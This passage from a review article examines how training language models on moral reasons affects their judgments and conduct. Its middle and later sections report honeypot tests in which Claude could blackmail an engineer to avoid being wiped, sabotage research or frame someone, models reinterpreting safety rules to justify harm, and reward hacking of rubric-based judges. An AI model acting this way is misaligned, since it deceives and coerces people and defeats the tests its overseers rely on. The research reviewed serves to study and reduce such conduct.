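| Stage one only | 0.368 | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Further practice | 0.404 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Contrastive loss | 0.337 | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Both | 0.409 | 84.5% | 77.2% |

As Sun and colleagues describe it, stage two changes only the generators, so any improvement in verdicts should come from the text that the generators pass to the classifier. This is a point in favour of written reasons. But the contrastive loss alone improved the verdicts while making the norms less like those people wrote, so text that helps a classifier isn't necessarily text that people would recognise as the reason.

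### Distilling a larger model's reasons

Chakraborty and colleagues used distillation to test whether a small model could learn the moral reasoning of a large one. Two teacher models, Llama-3.3 70B and Mistral Large, wrote a reason and then a decision for each case. The student, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, learned to reproduce this text. Its training sets contained 40,000 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, 18,164 from ETHICS and 882 from UniMoral.

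The basic loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

L_distill = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the case, y_t is the next word piece in the teacher's answer, and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to each word piece in the teacher's answer. The formula gives every word piece the same weight, so a reason such as "The child could have fallen" counts as much as filler of the same length. The student can therefore lower the loss by learning to reason like the teacher, but also by learning phrases the teacher often uses.

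Chakraborty and colleagues added a consistency term to address this:

L_total = L_distill + 0.5 × L_consistency

The term should measure whether the student's reasoning means the same as the teacher's, even if the wording differs. The paper's example of how to compute it is an entailment score, the kind of estimate that Rao's team used to find duplicate contexts. The description of the method doesn't specify what the researchers computed. This matters because an entailment score needs finished text from the student, and ordinary fine-tuning can't trace the effect of a small parameter change through the step where the student picks a word. Reinforcement learning could avoid this problem, as could comparing the two models' internal representations, but the two methods might give different results.

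Accuracy rose on all three datasets, and rose most with first-principles reasoning. The main results compare the student only before and after distillation, not with a student trained without the consistency term or fine-tuned on the same cases with verdicts alone. The student scored between 54% and 63% before distillation, and training on tens of thousands of labelled cases would probably have raised those scores even without reasons. The experiment also left out MoralExceptQA, the one dataset in the paper where the rule stays the same and the facts change. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to do better on familiar kinds of case, but not that the teacher's reasons caused the improvement.

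### Word patterns and implied meaning

Liu and colleagues suggest a reason why training on moral text might not generalise. A language model learns what words mean largely from the words that appear around them, so it represents texts with similar wording in similar ways. But moral meaning often depends on what a text implies. Two situations in Social Chemistry 101, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed", have the same foundation label, subversion of authority, but almost no wording in common. Conversely, the two ladder stories involve the same action but have different verdicts. Liu and colleagues call the gap between word patterns and implied meaning the pragmatic dilemma, after pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning.

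They support the argument by comparing how BERT learns moral foundations with how it learns sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. As they gave BERT more examples, up to 210,000, its accuracy on new examples kept rising for sentiment, but for foundations it didn't improve on Social Chemistry 101 and improved only slightly on the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), a collection of chatbot replies with rules of thumb. They also found that fine-tuned models tend to give a new case the same judgments as training cases that they represent similarly. This held for at least 97% of new cases when the models predicted judgments.

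The evidence fits their explanation, but it fits others too. People often disagree about foundation labels, and many would label the birthday party as care. If the labels are inconsistent, accuracy on new cases will level off however well a model has learned the foundations. Liu and colleagues reply that difficulty isn't the main problem, because BERT reached nearly 100% on its training examples when it classified rules of thumb. But a model can also memorise inconsistent labels. Relying on similar cases isn't necessarily a weakness either, since a person who judges the ladder rescue by remembering another rescue does the same. It depends on whether the cases are similar in their wording or in their morally relevant facts.

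Their experiment on written reasons comes closest to the comparison this question needs. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 10,000 examples in four ways. One version wrote only a judgment, such as "You should". The others first wrote a moral foundation, a rule of thumb or both. The scores measure how many words the model's judgment shares with the reference, from 0 to 1:

| What the model writes before the judgment | Social Chemistry 101 | MIC |
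|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Foundation and rule | 0.463 | 0.306 |

Naming the foundation helped on both datasets. The rule of thumb, which is much closer to a reason, helped on one and slightly hurt on the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that rules complicate training because they are much longer than judgments.

Word overlap is as poor a measure for verdicts as it was for the explanations in NormLens, though, since "It's good" and "It's bad" share a word but are opposites. The Social Chemistry 101 scores are also suspiciously similar, as a single category, a full sentence and the two together all doubled the overlap to almost exactly the same value. If the content of the reason had caused the improvement, the scores would probably differ. The models may have learned the expected format for a judgment. Training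 on shuffled foundations and rules would help distinguish these two possibilities.

The group's later remedy makes the implied steps explicit by having the model link the situation to a moral foundation and then the foundation to a judgment. Work from 2026 applies this approach to diagnosing and correcting moral errors. The 2025 table already supports a simple version, since writing the foundation first did best or tied for best on both datasets. This result carries the same uncertainty, because crediting the moral link would require showing that a model does clearly worse when it writes a randomly chosen foundation first.

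### Choosing between human and generated reasons

Human-written reasons are the natural training data for matching people, but they are scarce and reflect whoever wrote them. BERTimbau, for example, learned from one person's highlights. People's reasons may also be justifications constructed after the judgment, as Haidt argued. A 2024 study tried to avoid this problem by fine-tuning language models on brain scans of people judging moral cases. The training didn't significantly improve the match between the models and brain activity, so there is no evidence yet that brain scans can replace stated reasons.

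A model can generate reasons for tens of thousands of cases at low cost, but it will also produce a defence of almost any conclusion. One of the GPT-3.5 reasons that Sun and colleagues printed defends drawing on a wall with crayons as "an act of self-expression and creativity". Three students checked 50 of the generated reasons for offensive or biased content and found no problems, but they did not assess whether the reasons were good. As with the reasons in δ-Rules-of-Thumb, someone has to check that each reason both supports the assigned side and explains the case.

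A sensible compromise is to collect verdicts from people, have a model generate candidate reasons for those verdicts, and have people reject any that omit the deciding fact. For the ladder rescue, "he was trying to help" should fail this check and "the child could have fallen" should pass. The test set needs reasons that people wrote without seeing a model's version. Otherwise a student model that has copied its teacher will score well because the test reasons share the teacher's style.

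Copied style is easiest to spot when explanations improve but verdicts don't. On moral categories, the words mBERT chose to explain its labels moved closer to the annotators' choices, while the labels themselves got worse. Stock phrases are another sign. Two of the printed GPT-3.5 reasons contain the phrase "disrespectful and hurtful", and a student model trained on thousands of such sentences could easily apply that phrase to the man with the ladder in both stories. A reason can also contradict the verdict it accompanies, as in ClarityEthic's supposed defence of the parent who told her baby she hated her.

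New cases from the same dataset may not reveal any of this, because the same habits tend to work on them. Fu and Rizoiu used outside datasets, which are a better test. Despite its training on labels and highlights, CHARM scored an F1 of 0.67 on the vignettes of moral violations, the texts most like the ladder story. Qwen-32B, a larger model that was only prompted, scored 0.79.

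## Training an assistant on the reasons for good conduct

Adding reasons to the training data of small models usually changed their verdicts by a few points at most. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in Claude, Anthropic's family of assistants. They compared training on examples of good conduct with training on examples that also explain the conduct.

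The study measures models against Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should think, behave and rank its priorities, not against a survey of people's moral intuitions. It tests what a model does in scenarios, rather than how it judges someone else's act. Anthropic also designed the training and tested its own models. The study matters here because it compares training on reasons with training on demonstrations alone, in a model family that people use.

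### Demonstrations with and without ethical reasoning

The tests are honeypots, fictional scenarios that offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, Claude handles a company's email and reads that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe Claude. It also finds evidence that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him into calling off the wipe. Two other tests offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across the three tests.

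Kutasov's team had Claude generate similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new replies under temporary instructions, which it deleted before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, avoid deception and object openly to unjust rules, but leave the final decision to people. The team again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and the replies now tended to discuss ethics and values.

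| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set. The 3% comes from the best of eight instructions, scored on the same tests, so luck may explain some of the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain all 12 points.

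The most surprising result is in the bottom row, for training data in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The model trained on these data did as well as one trained on 28 times as much material resembling the tests. It also had the best overall misconduct score on a broader automated assessment, ahead of both models trained on honeypots with reasoning.

### How Claude wrote the advice

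Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data in six steps:

1. It divided the constitution into smaller parts.
2. For each part, it invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. It drafted the user's message.
4. It reviewed and rewrote the message, for example because real users rarely introduce themselves by name.
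5. It drafted a reply under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it as closely as possible.

The team then left out individual steps. Without step 4, the misconduct rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the rate for the full process. Without step 6, it was 19%, close to the 22% rate for the model with no extra training. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on the final rewrite in step 6, even though the drafts from step 5 already followed an instruction based on the constitution.

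In a transcript that the researchers picked at random, the trained assistant, Claude, gives reasons that depend on the facts of the case. A security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. It adds that a heat emergency and a mild spring night call for different levels of caution.

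The advice data are closer to the tests than the change of format suggests. Before Claude invented any scenarios, the researchers gave it a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

"Reasoning" also has a narrow meaning in this study, referring only to the explanation that the user sees. The datasets had extended thinking (Anthropic's version of thinking mode) turned off, so the method is closer to fine-tuning on written rationales than to training a model's private deliberation.

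### Whether the reasons caused the improvement

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when the assistant shows admirable reasoning for its conduct. The comparison between 15% and 3% partly supports this. A filter had removed misconduct from both sets, so something else in the replies must account for the gap, but the reasoning is only one possible explanation.

The temporary instruction asked for particular values as well as careful thought. A model that learns to oppose deception and defer to people is unlikely to resort to blackmail, whether or not it learns why deception is wrong. The two sample replies in the post's appendix also differ in several ways. Both reject the misconduct, and even the one written without an instruction gives a reason, that sabotage would compromise the assistant's integrity. The one written with the instruction lists more considerations, including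 that the company fires people for unauthorised changes. It also includes a plan to document the problem and raise it through proper channels, which a model could learn to do as a habit.

Another of the eight instructions, labelled "Ruthless", told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Kutasov and colleagues write that placing this instruction before well-behaved replies during training reduces misconduct more. This instruction adds no ethical reasons, so the pairing of prompt and reply evidently can matter too.

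The final rewrite is even harder to interpret. In step 6, Claude had to bring the reply closer to the constitution, which could mean giving better reasons, but also writing more clearly, using a calmer tone or changing the advice. None of the six steps filters the drafts by their advice. If some drafts told users to get around their supervisors and the rewrites told them not to, the model learned from corrected verdicts as well as improved reasons.

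One inexpensive check would start from the transcripts that produced the 3% rate. Researchers could delete the ethical reasoning, leave the conduct as it is, and train a fresh copy of the model. A rate that stayed near 3% would show that the reasoning wasn't necessary. If the rate rose, the next step would be to compare real and shuffled reasons, as in a fair test of fine-tuning, with two further versions added. Suppose a user's neighbour refused yesterday to lend her ladder, she is away today, and the user asks whether to take it anyway:

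| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Fitting reason | Leave the ladder where it is. She said no yesterday, and she decides who uses her things. |
| Generic reason | Leave the ladder where it is. Integrity matters, and small choices shape the person you become. |
| Shuffled reason | Leave the ladder where it is. Your colleague shared those figures in confidence, and publishing them would betray her. |
| Practical help only | Leave the ladder where it is. The hardware shop rents ladders by the day, and most will reach a gutter. |

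One model should write all four versions at equal length, and raters who don't know the purpose should score them for quality and tone. The generic version is important because a shuffled reason also makes the reply less well written. If generic reasons worked as well as fitting ones, ethical language alone would be enough.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes similar training for Gemini 3 Flash. Advice-style fine-tuning improved the model on all four safety tests, including one in which a simulated therapy client tries to get the model to endorse his delusions. This suggests that the method works outside Anthropic. But the study compared the fine-tuned model with one that had no advice-style data, rather than one trained on advice without reasons, so it doesn't show whether the reasons caused the improvement.

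The same project shows how readily models pick up habits that nobody meant to teach. After training on examples of sensible clarifying questions, one early model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Google DeepMind also retrained a model without the replies that opened by validating the user's emotions. The share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test barely changed. Removing replies that opened with a direct answer also changed the model's style but not its score. Neither habit seems to explain the gain on that test, and the same procedure could test other features of tone.

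### Documents and stories about principles

Kutasov's team also taught the constitution more directly. They trained a base model, one that has not yet learned to act as an assistant, on synthetic blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. They added stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains its decisions. They then gave the model ordinary chat training. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target blackmail.

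The stories were meant to convey the reasons behind actions, and many portrayed an AI with good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. They also found that the trained models answered questions about values differently when asked "what does Claude think" rather than "what do you think", and that this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn the constitution's description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

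A control in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) shows why the content of such documents needs separate testing. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, a second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. The first two copies scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and both did at least as well as the third on all seven, so the benefit may have come from reading about the topic, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behaved. Blackmail was an exception, where the good examples produced better conduct. The documents were fictional scenarios and did not discuss a constitution, but researchers could use the same design to test documents that do.

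### Model Spec Midtraining

Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its later fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train a model on synthetic documents about a specification, a written description of how the model should behave. They then fine-tuned the model on example conversations, and expected the documents to determine which principle it would learn from the examples.

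In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explain these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explain them by a liking for American things. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training examples for moral conduct are often compatible with more than one reason too. For example, "Don't take the ladder after she refused" fits both respect for the neighbour and fear of getting caught.

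Li's team then wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They tested two models from the Qwen family on honeypots like Anthropic's:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

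The advantage depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on nearly 80,000 examples with written reasoning brought misconduct almost to zero without the documents, so adding them made no visible difference on these tests.

A further experiment compared kinds of specification. All three versions contained the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the last divided them into many subrules and matched the explained version in length. The amount of training text was also equal. For the ladder, the versions might look like this:

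| Specification | Ladder equivalent |
|---|---|
| Rules only | Ask before you borrow. |
| Values explained | Ask before you borrow, because the owner has the right to decide who uses her things. |
| More subrules | Ask before you borrow. Ask even if the owner is out. Ask again each time. |

Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in reducing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5-32B, misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%, respectively. Because length and quantity were equal, this is better evidence than Anthropic's comparison that the content of reasons matters. But it concerns unjustified exceptions, and doesn't show whether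 a model that knows the purpose of a rule also makes justified ones, such as taking the ladder to save a child.

### How well the effect holds up

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models, each with both sets of documents. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations, or simply made it more pro-American or thriftier whatever came next. If T is how strongly a model expresses the value, the effect of interest is

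[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

If the documents raise pro-American answers by 30 points with the cheese conversations and by 20 points without them, the effect is 10 points. Baines and colleagues tested twelve combinations. Six showed a clear positive effect, one showed a marginal effect, and five showed an effect indistinguishable from zero. Their Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability.

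The honeypot results replicated better, but a few bad examples weakened them considerably. In the repeat with Qwen2.5-32B, training on the documents followed by fine-tuning reduced misconduct to 6%. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, the rate was 31%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents. When 20% were contradictory, the rate was no lower than that of a model given neither stage of training.

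Baines and colleagues also invented a shipping company whose AI clerks assign crews to trading runs, either by a charter of fair-allocation rules or by lowest cost. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 assignments that fitted both the charter and lowest cost. The model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the assignments with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, yet in conversation the model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

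In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had also been trained on documents about the charter, and 19% if it hadn't. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions, so part of it came from the examples. General descriptions may work better for moral principles, since the charter ranks crews by details such as their registry number, which nobody could work out from understanding fairness.

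The documents' effect also depends on the training that follows. Anthropic found that the benefit of its constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless conduct, which the documents encouraged. Baines and colleagues rewarded assignments that fitted both motives equally well. When one of their models reasoned before answering, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew.

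## Rewarding moral reasoning with reinforcement learning

When Baines and colleagues rewarded crew assignments, a program could check each one against the rules. Reinforcement learning works in mathematics and coding because a program can likewise compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. A moral reason has no known solution to check it against. Two people may both call it wrong to take the ladder after a refusal, give different reasons, and both have a point. Anyone who wants to reward moral reasoning has to score something else, and the model will learn whatever raises that score.

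In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to one prompt. Training compares each answer's reward, r_i, with the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely. Only reward differences within the group matter, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if every answer to it earns the same reward.

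### Verdict, theory or argument

Suppose a model writes three answers to the ladder story in which the neighbour had already refused. The ratings below are invented, but they show how much depends on what the reward checks:

| Answer | Matches most people's verdict | Matches utilitarianism | Quality of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong. It is her ladder and she had already refused. | High | Low | High |
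| Wrong. He might have fallen off it. | High | Low | Low |
| Not wrong. She wasn't using it, he put it back undamaged, and clean gutters keep both houses dry. | Low | High | High |

A reward based only on the verdict is the same whether the model cites the refusal or the irrelevant risk of a fall. The reasons may still improve indirectly, because the model writes them first and better reasons may lead to better verdicts. Training also requires reference verdicts to compare with the model's. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a reward model trained on labels produced without human annotators. It predicted moral judgments correctly 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the accuracy of a version trained on human labels, but it still misjudged about one case in four.

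Rewarding a model for following a moral theory sets a definite target, although people who don't hold the theory may reject the result. Rewarding argument quality doesn't require agreement on the verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ask an evaluator model questions such as "Is the reasoning logically consistent?" and use its probability of a positive answer as the reward. The answer about clean gutters could easily score well on that question.

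### MoralReason and three ethical theories

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model to follow utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics (judging an act by what it would show about a person's character). They took 680 scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset where human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4 then reasoned through every scenario under each theory and picked an action, producing 2,040 reasoning traces. These choices are the labels, so they reflect one model's interpretation of each theory. In one scenario, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. The label is to kill him under utilitarianism and to refuse under the other two theories.

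The reward adds a score for the decision to a score for the reasoning:

| Part of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the action labelled for the theory | +3 |
| Chooses the other action | −1 |
| Makes no clear choice | −3 |
| Uses words from the theory's keyword list | +0.3 per keyword, up to +2 |

An and Du capped the keyword bonus so that a wrong choice always earns less than a right one. An answer with the wrong action and every keyword earns 1, while one with the right action and no keywords earns 3. But GRPO compares answers within a group, and An and Du used groups of four. If all four choose the right action and contain zero, one, two and three keywords, their rewards are 3.0, 3.3, 3.6 and 3.9. These rewards differ only because of the keywords, so training on that prompt only pushes the model to use more of them. The reward is calculated without comparing the model's reasoning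 with Claude's traces.

An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each theory. They used only scenarios on which the theories disagreed, 119 for training and another 50 for testing. The test prompt did not mention any theory.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
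| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained on virtue ethics | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

Two of the copies clearly carried the theory over to new scenarios. The third never beat its starting score, so its row repeats that score. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but a starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve.

The scores exaggerate the size of the shift. They come from this formula, where s_f is the share of a theory's labelled actions that the model chose:

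score_f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ)

The sum runs over all three theories, and a small τ magnifies the differences between their shares. Since two shares can differ by at most 1, scores of 0.964 and 0.014 are possible only if τ is below about 0.24. If τ were 0.1, the utilitarian copy would have chosen utilitarian actions about 42 percentage points more often than deontological ones. That is a large shift, but a score of 0.964 doesn't mean the copy chose utilitarian actions 96% of the time. An and Du also reported each copy's best score on the test scenarios at any point in training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then declined, so its final score was lower than the one in the table.

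These results don't measure agreement with people, since the reward didn't use human verdicts, and the original annotators had disagreed about these scenarios anyway. Training on a single theory may reduce agreement. Standard utilitarianism gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's, so a model that applied it strictly would lose the partiality that Sauter and Schirmer found in people's verdicts. Most people also mix considerations. They may count lives in one case and refuse to kill a helpless enemy in the next, and a reward for one theory penalizes whichever of these judgments don't fit it.

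### A tournament of arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tests whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. The three work at Google DeepMind and used its Gemma-4 models.

The dilemmas had to be ones that no compromise could resolve, because a model could otherwise earn its reward by proposing one. A large Gemma model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logical statements. The logic solver Z3 then checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The ladder emergency would pass too, since the man can save the child or wait for the neighbour's permission, but not both. It would fail if he could phone her.

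In this example, the solver treats both duties as absolute, so it can't represent that saving a child outweighs asking permission. It would class the rescue as a true dilemma, although hardly anyone would find it difficult. The solver also checks only the translation, not the novel itself. The sample translation in the extraction prompt, about stealing bread for a starving child, would fail the check because it lists the theft as a fact, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to fulfil.

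Each prompt paired a dilemma with one of five ethical theories, which made 780 prompts. Gemma-4 4B, the smaller of the trained models, wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from that theory. The same model then acted as judge and compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt. The judge considered 15 features of a good argument, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections, and then named an overall winner. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

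A formula that allows for ties turned these results into a strength, s, for each answer. The probability that answer i beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν e^(s_j))

where ν, which is greater than 1, sets how common ties are. Take two answers with strengths 1 and 0, and let ν be 1.5:

- The stronger answer wins with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.5), or 64%.
- The weaker one wins with probability 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 2.718), or 20%.
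- The remaining 16% is the probability of a tie.

With ν at 1, ties would disappear and the stronger answer would win 73% of the time. In training, the researchers fitted the strengths to the tournament results, then subtracted a penalty for length:

r_i = s_i − 0.30 × (length_i − average length) / standard deviation of length

An answer one standard deviation longer than its group's average loses 0.30. The final training signal is r_i minus the average r of the other seven answers in the group. This signal applies only to the visible answer, not to the model's private thinking.

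Nothing in this procedure checks the verdict. An answer could recommend either course of action and win, provided that the judge preferred its argument.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had rated. When the small judge picked the same winner whichever argument came first, its choice matched people's ratings 78.5% of the time, close to the large model's 80.4%. But it failed to pick a consistent winner in 33.5% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for the large model. The judge was therefore a reasonable guide to what people consider a good argument, although nobody tested it on the trained model's own arguments.

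### More consistent, but no better at judging

The researchers then tested the trained model on three kinds of material it hadn't trained on: ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, 1,391 everyday posts asking for advice, and 709 fables with five possible morals each. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting), using either random examples or ones that targeted the faults under test.

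| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Hedges its advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

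Training halved the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the options, and the model became much more direct. But its sycophancy hardly changed. In about 45% of disputes, it still sided with whichever party told the story. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on the fables.

The rise in accepted framing is small and hard to measure. The model under test scored its own replies. When the large Gemma model rescored them, the rate of accepted framing was 54.3% for the untrained model and 58.6% for the trained model. The two judges produced very different rates, but both rates rose after training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the most readily available premise, which is usually the one in the user's message. This is plausible, but they haven't tested whether the two changes develop together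 during training.

Few-shot prompting and tournament training each reduced some faults and made others worse. Four examples in a prompt reduced order effects more than the training did, so the model could already give more consistent verdicts without it. The targeted examples also cut sycophancy to 26.8%, while training did not reduce it. But they raised accepted framing to 29.0% and led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, compared with 103 with random examples, 5 without examples and 3 after training.

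The wording of the model's answers also changed between its first and second pass through the same training dilemmas. "Must" and "should", which the judge had favoured more strongly than any other measured feature of wording, became 24% to 49% more common, depending on the theory. "Because" became 22% to 29% less common under four of the five theories. This drop is unwelcome in a model that is supposed to explain its verdicts, since "because" often introduces the fact that decided the case. Over training, the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words, and the private thinking shrank from 392 to 265.

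Two variations kept the gain in consistency but were more sycophantic than the main version. One trained on synthetic dilemmas instead of scenes from novels (4.6 points more sycophantic), and the other also trained the private thinking (3.7 points more). The novels therefore don't explain the new wording, and training the private thinking doesn't remove the sycophancy.

These results come from one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Because the model judged itself throughout, the results can't separate the effect of rewarding arguments from the effect of self-judging. A larger model with an independent judge might do better. The experiment does show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, so consistency can't be used as a proxy for good judgment.

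### How a model learns to sound reasoned

A rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one, looks like a safer reward than a general impression of quality. *MoReBench* supplies more than 23,000 human-written criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned them into a reward:

r = (weight of good features present / total weight of good features) − (weight of bad features present / total weight of bad features)

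The resulting score ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge throughout training, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments for the main scenarios and 69% for the scenarios tied to an ethical theory. With the most effective training method, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the main scenarios rose from 0.37 to 0.67.

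That is a large gain, but the small judge seems to have produced the final scores as well as the rewards, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Zhang and colleagues also found that high-scoring answers resembled one another more for moral questions than for mathematics problems, and they conclude that moral training doesn't need methods that preserve variety. That similarity could be a problem when the goal is to match human reasons, because the annotators in the study by Machidon and colleagues often chose different principles for the same case, and a model that settles on one style of answer can't reproduce that range.

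Models trained with rubric rewards can learn reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak or a strong judge and had three frontier models recheck the results. They measured how often all three rejected the credit for criteria the model had newly learned to satisfy. With the weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

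The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups. The ladder examples are invented:

| Judge's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | Mentions the refusal and explains why it matters | "She had said no." |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says that the neighbour refused | "He knew how she would feel about it." |
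| Accepts a related point | 29.4% | Says that the neighbour refused | "People should respect each other's property." |

The last two mistakes are especially harmful here because they give a generic reason the same reward as one that contains the deciding fact. A model trained with such a judge gets little extra reward for mentioning the refusal.

A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves things out. After training with the strong judge in medicine, frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria that checked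 for errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance explains the decline, though they haven't tested it by changing the weights. The keyword bonus in MoralReason is an extreme case of the same design, since it rewards the presence of a word regardless of the sentence's meaning.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up rubric points. Suppose a rubric for the ladder case gives one point each for naming the refusal, explaining why it matters, mentioning trust, acknowledging the man's need and suggesting another way to get a ladder. An answer that ignores the refusal can still score three out of five. In the medical experiments, inserting a relevant term without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

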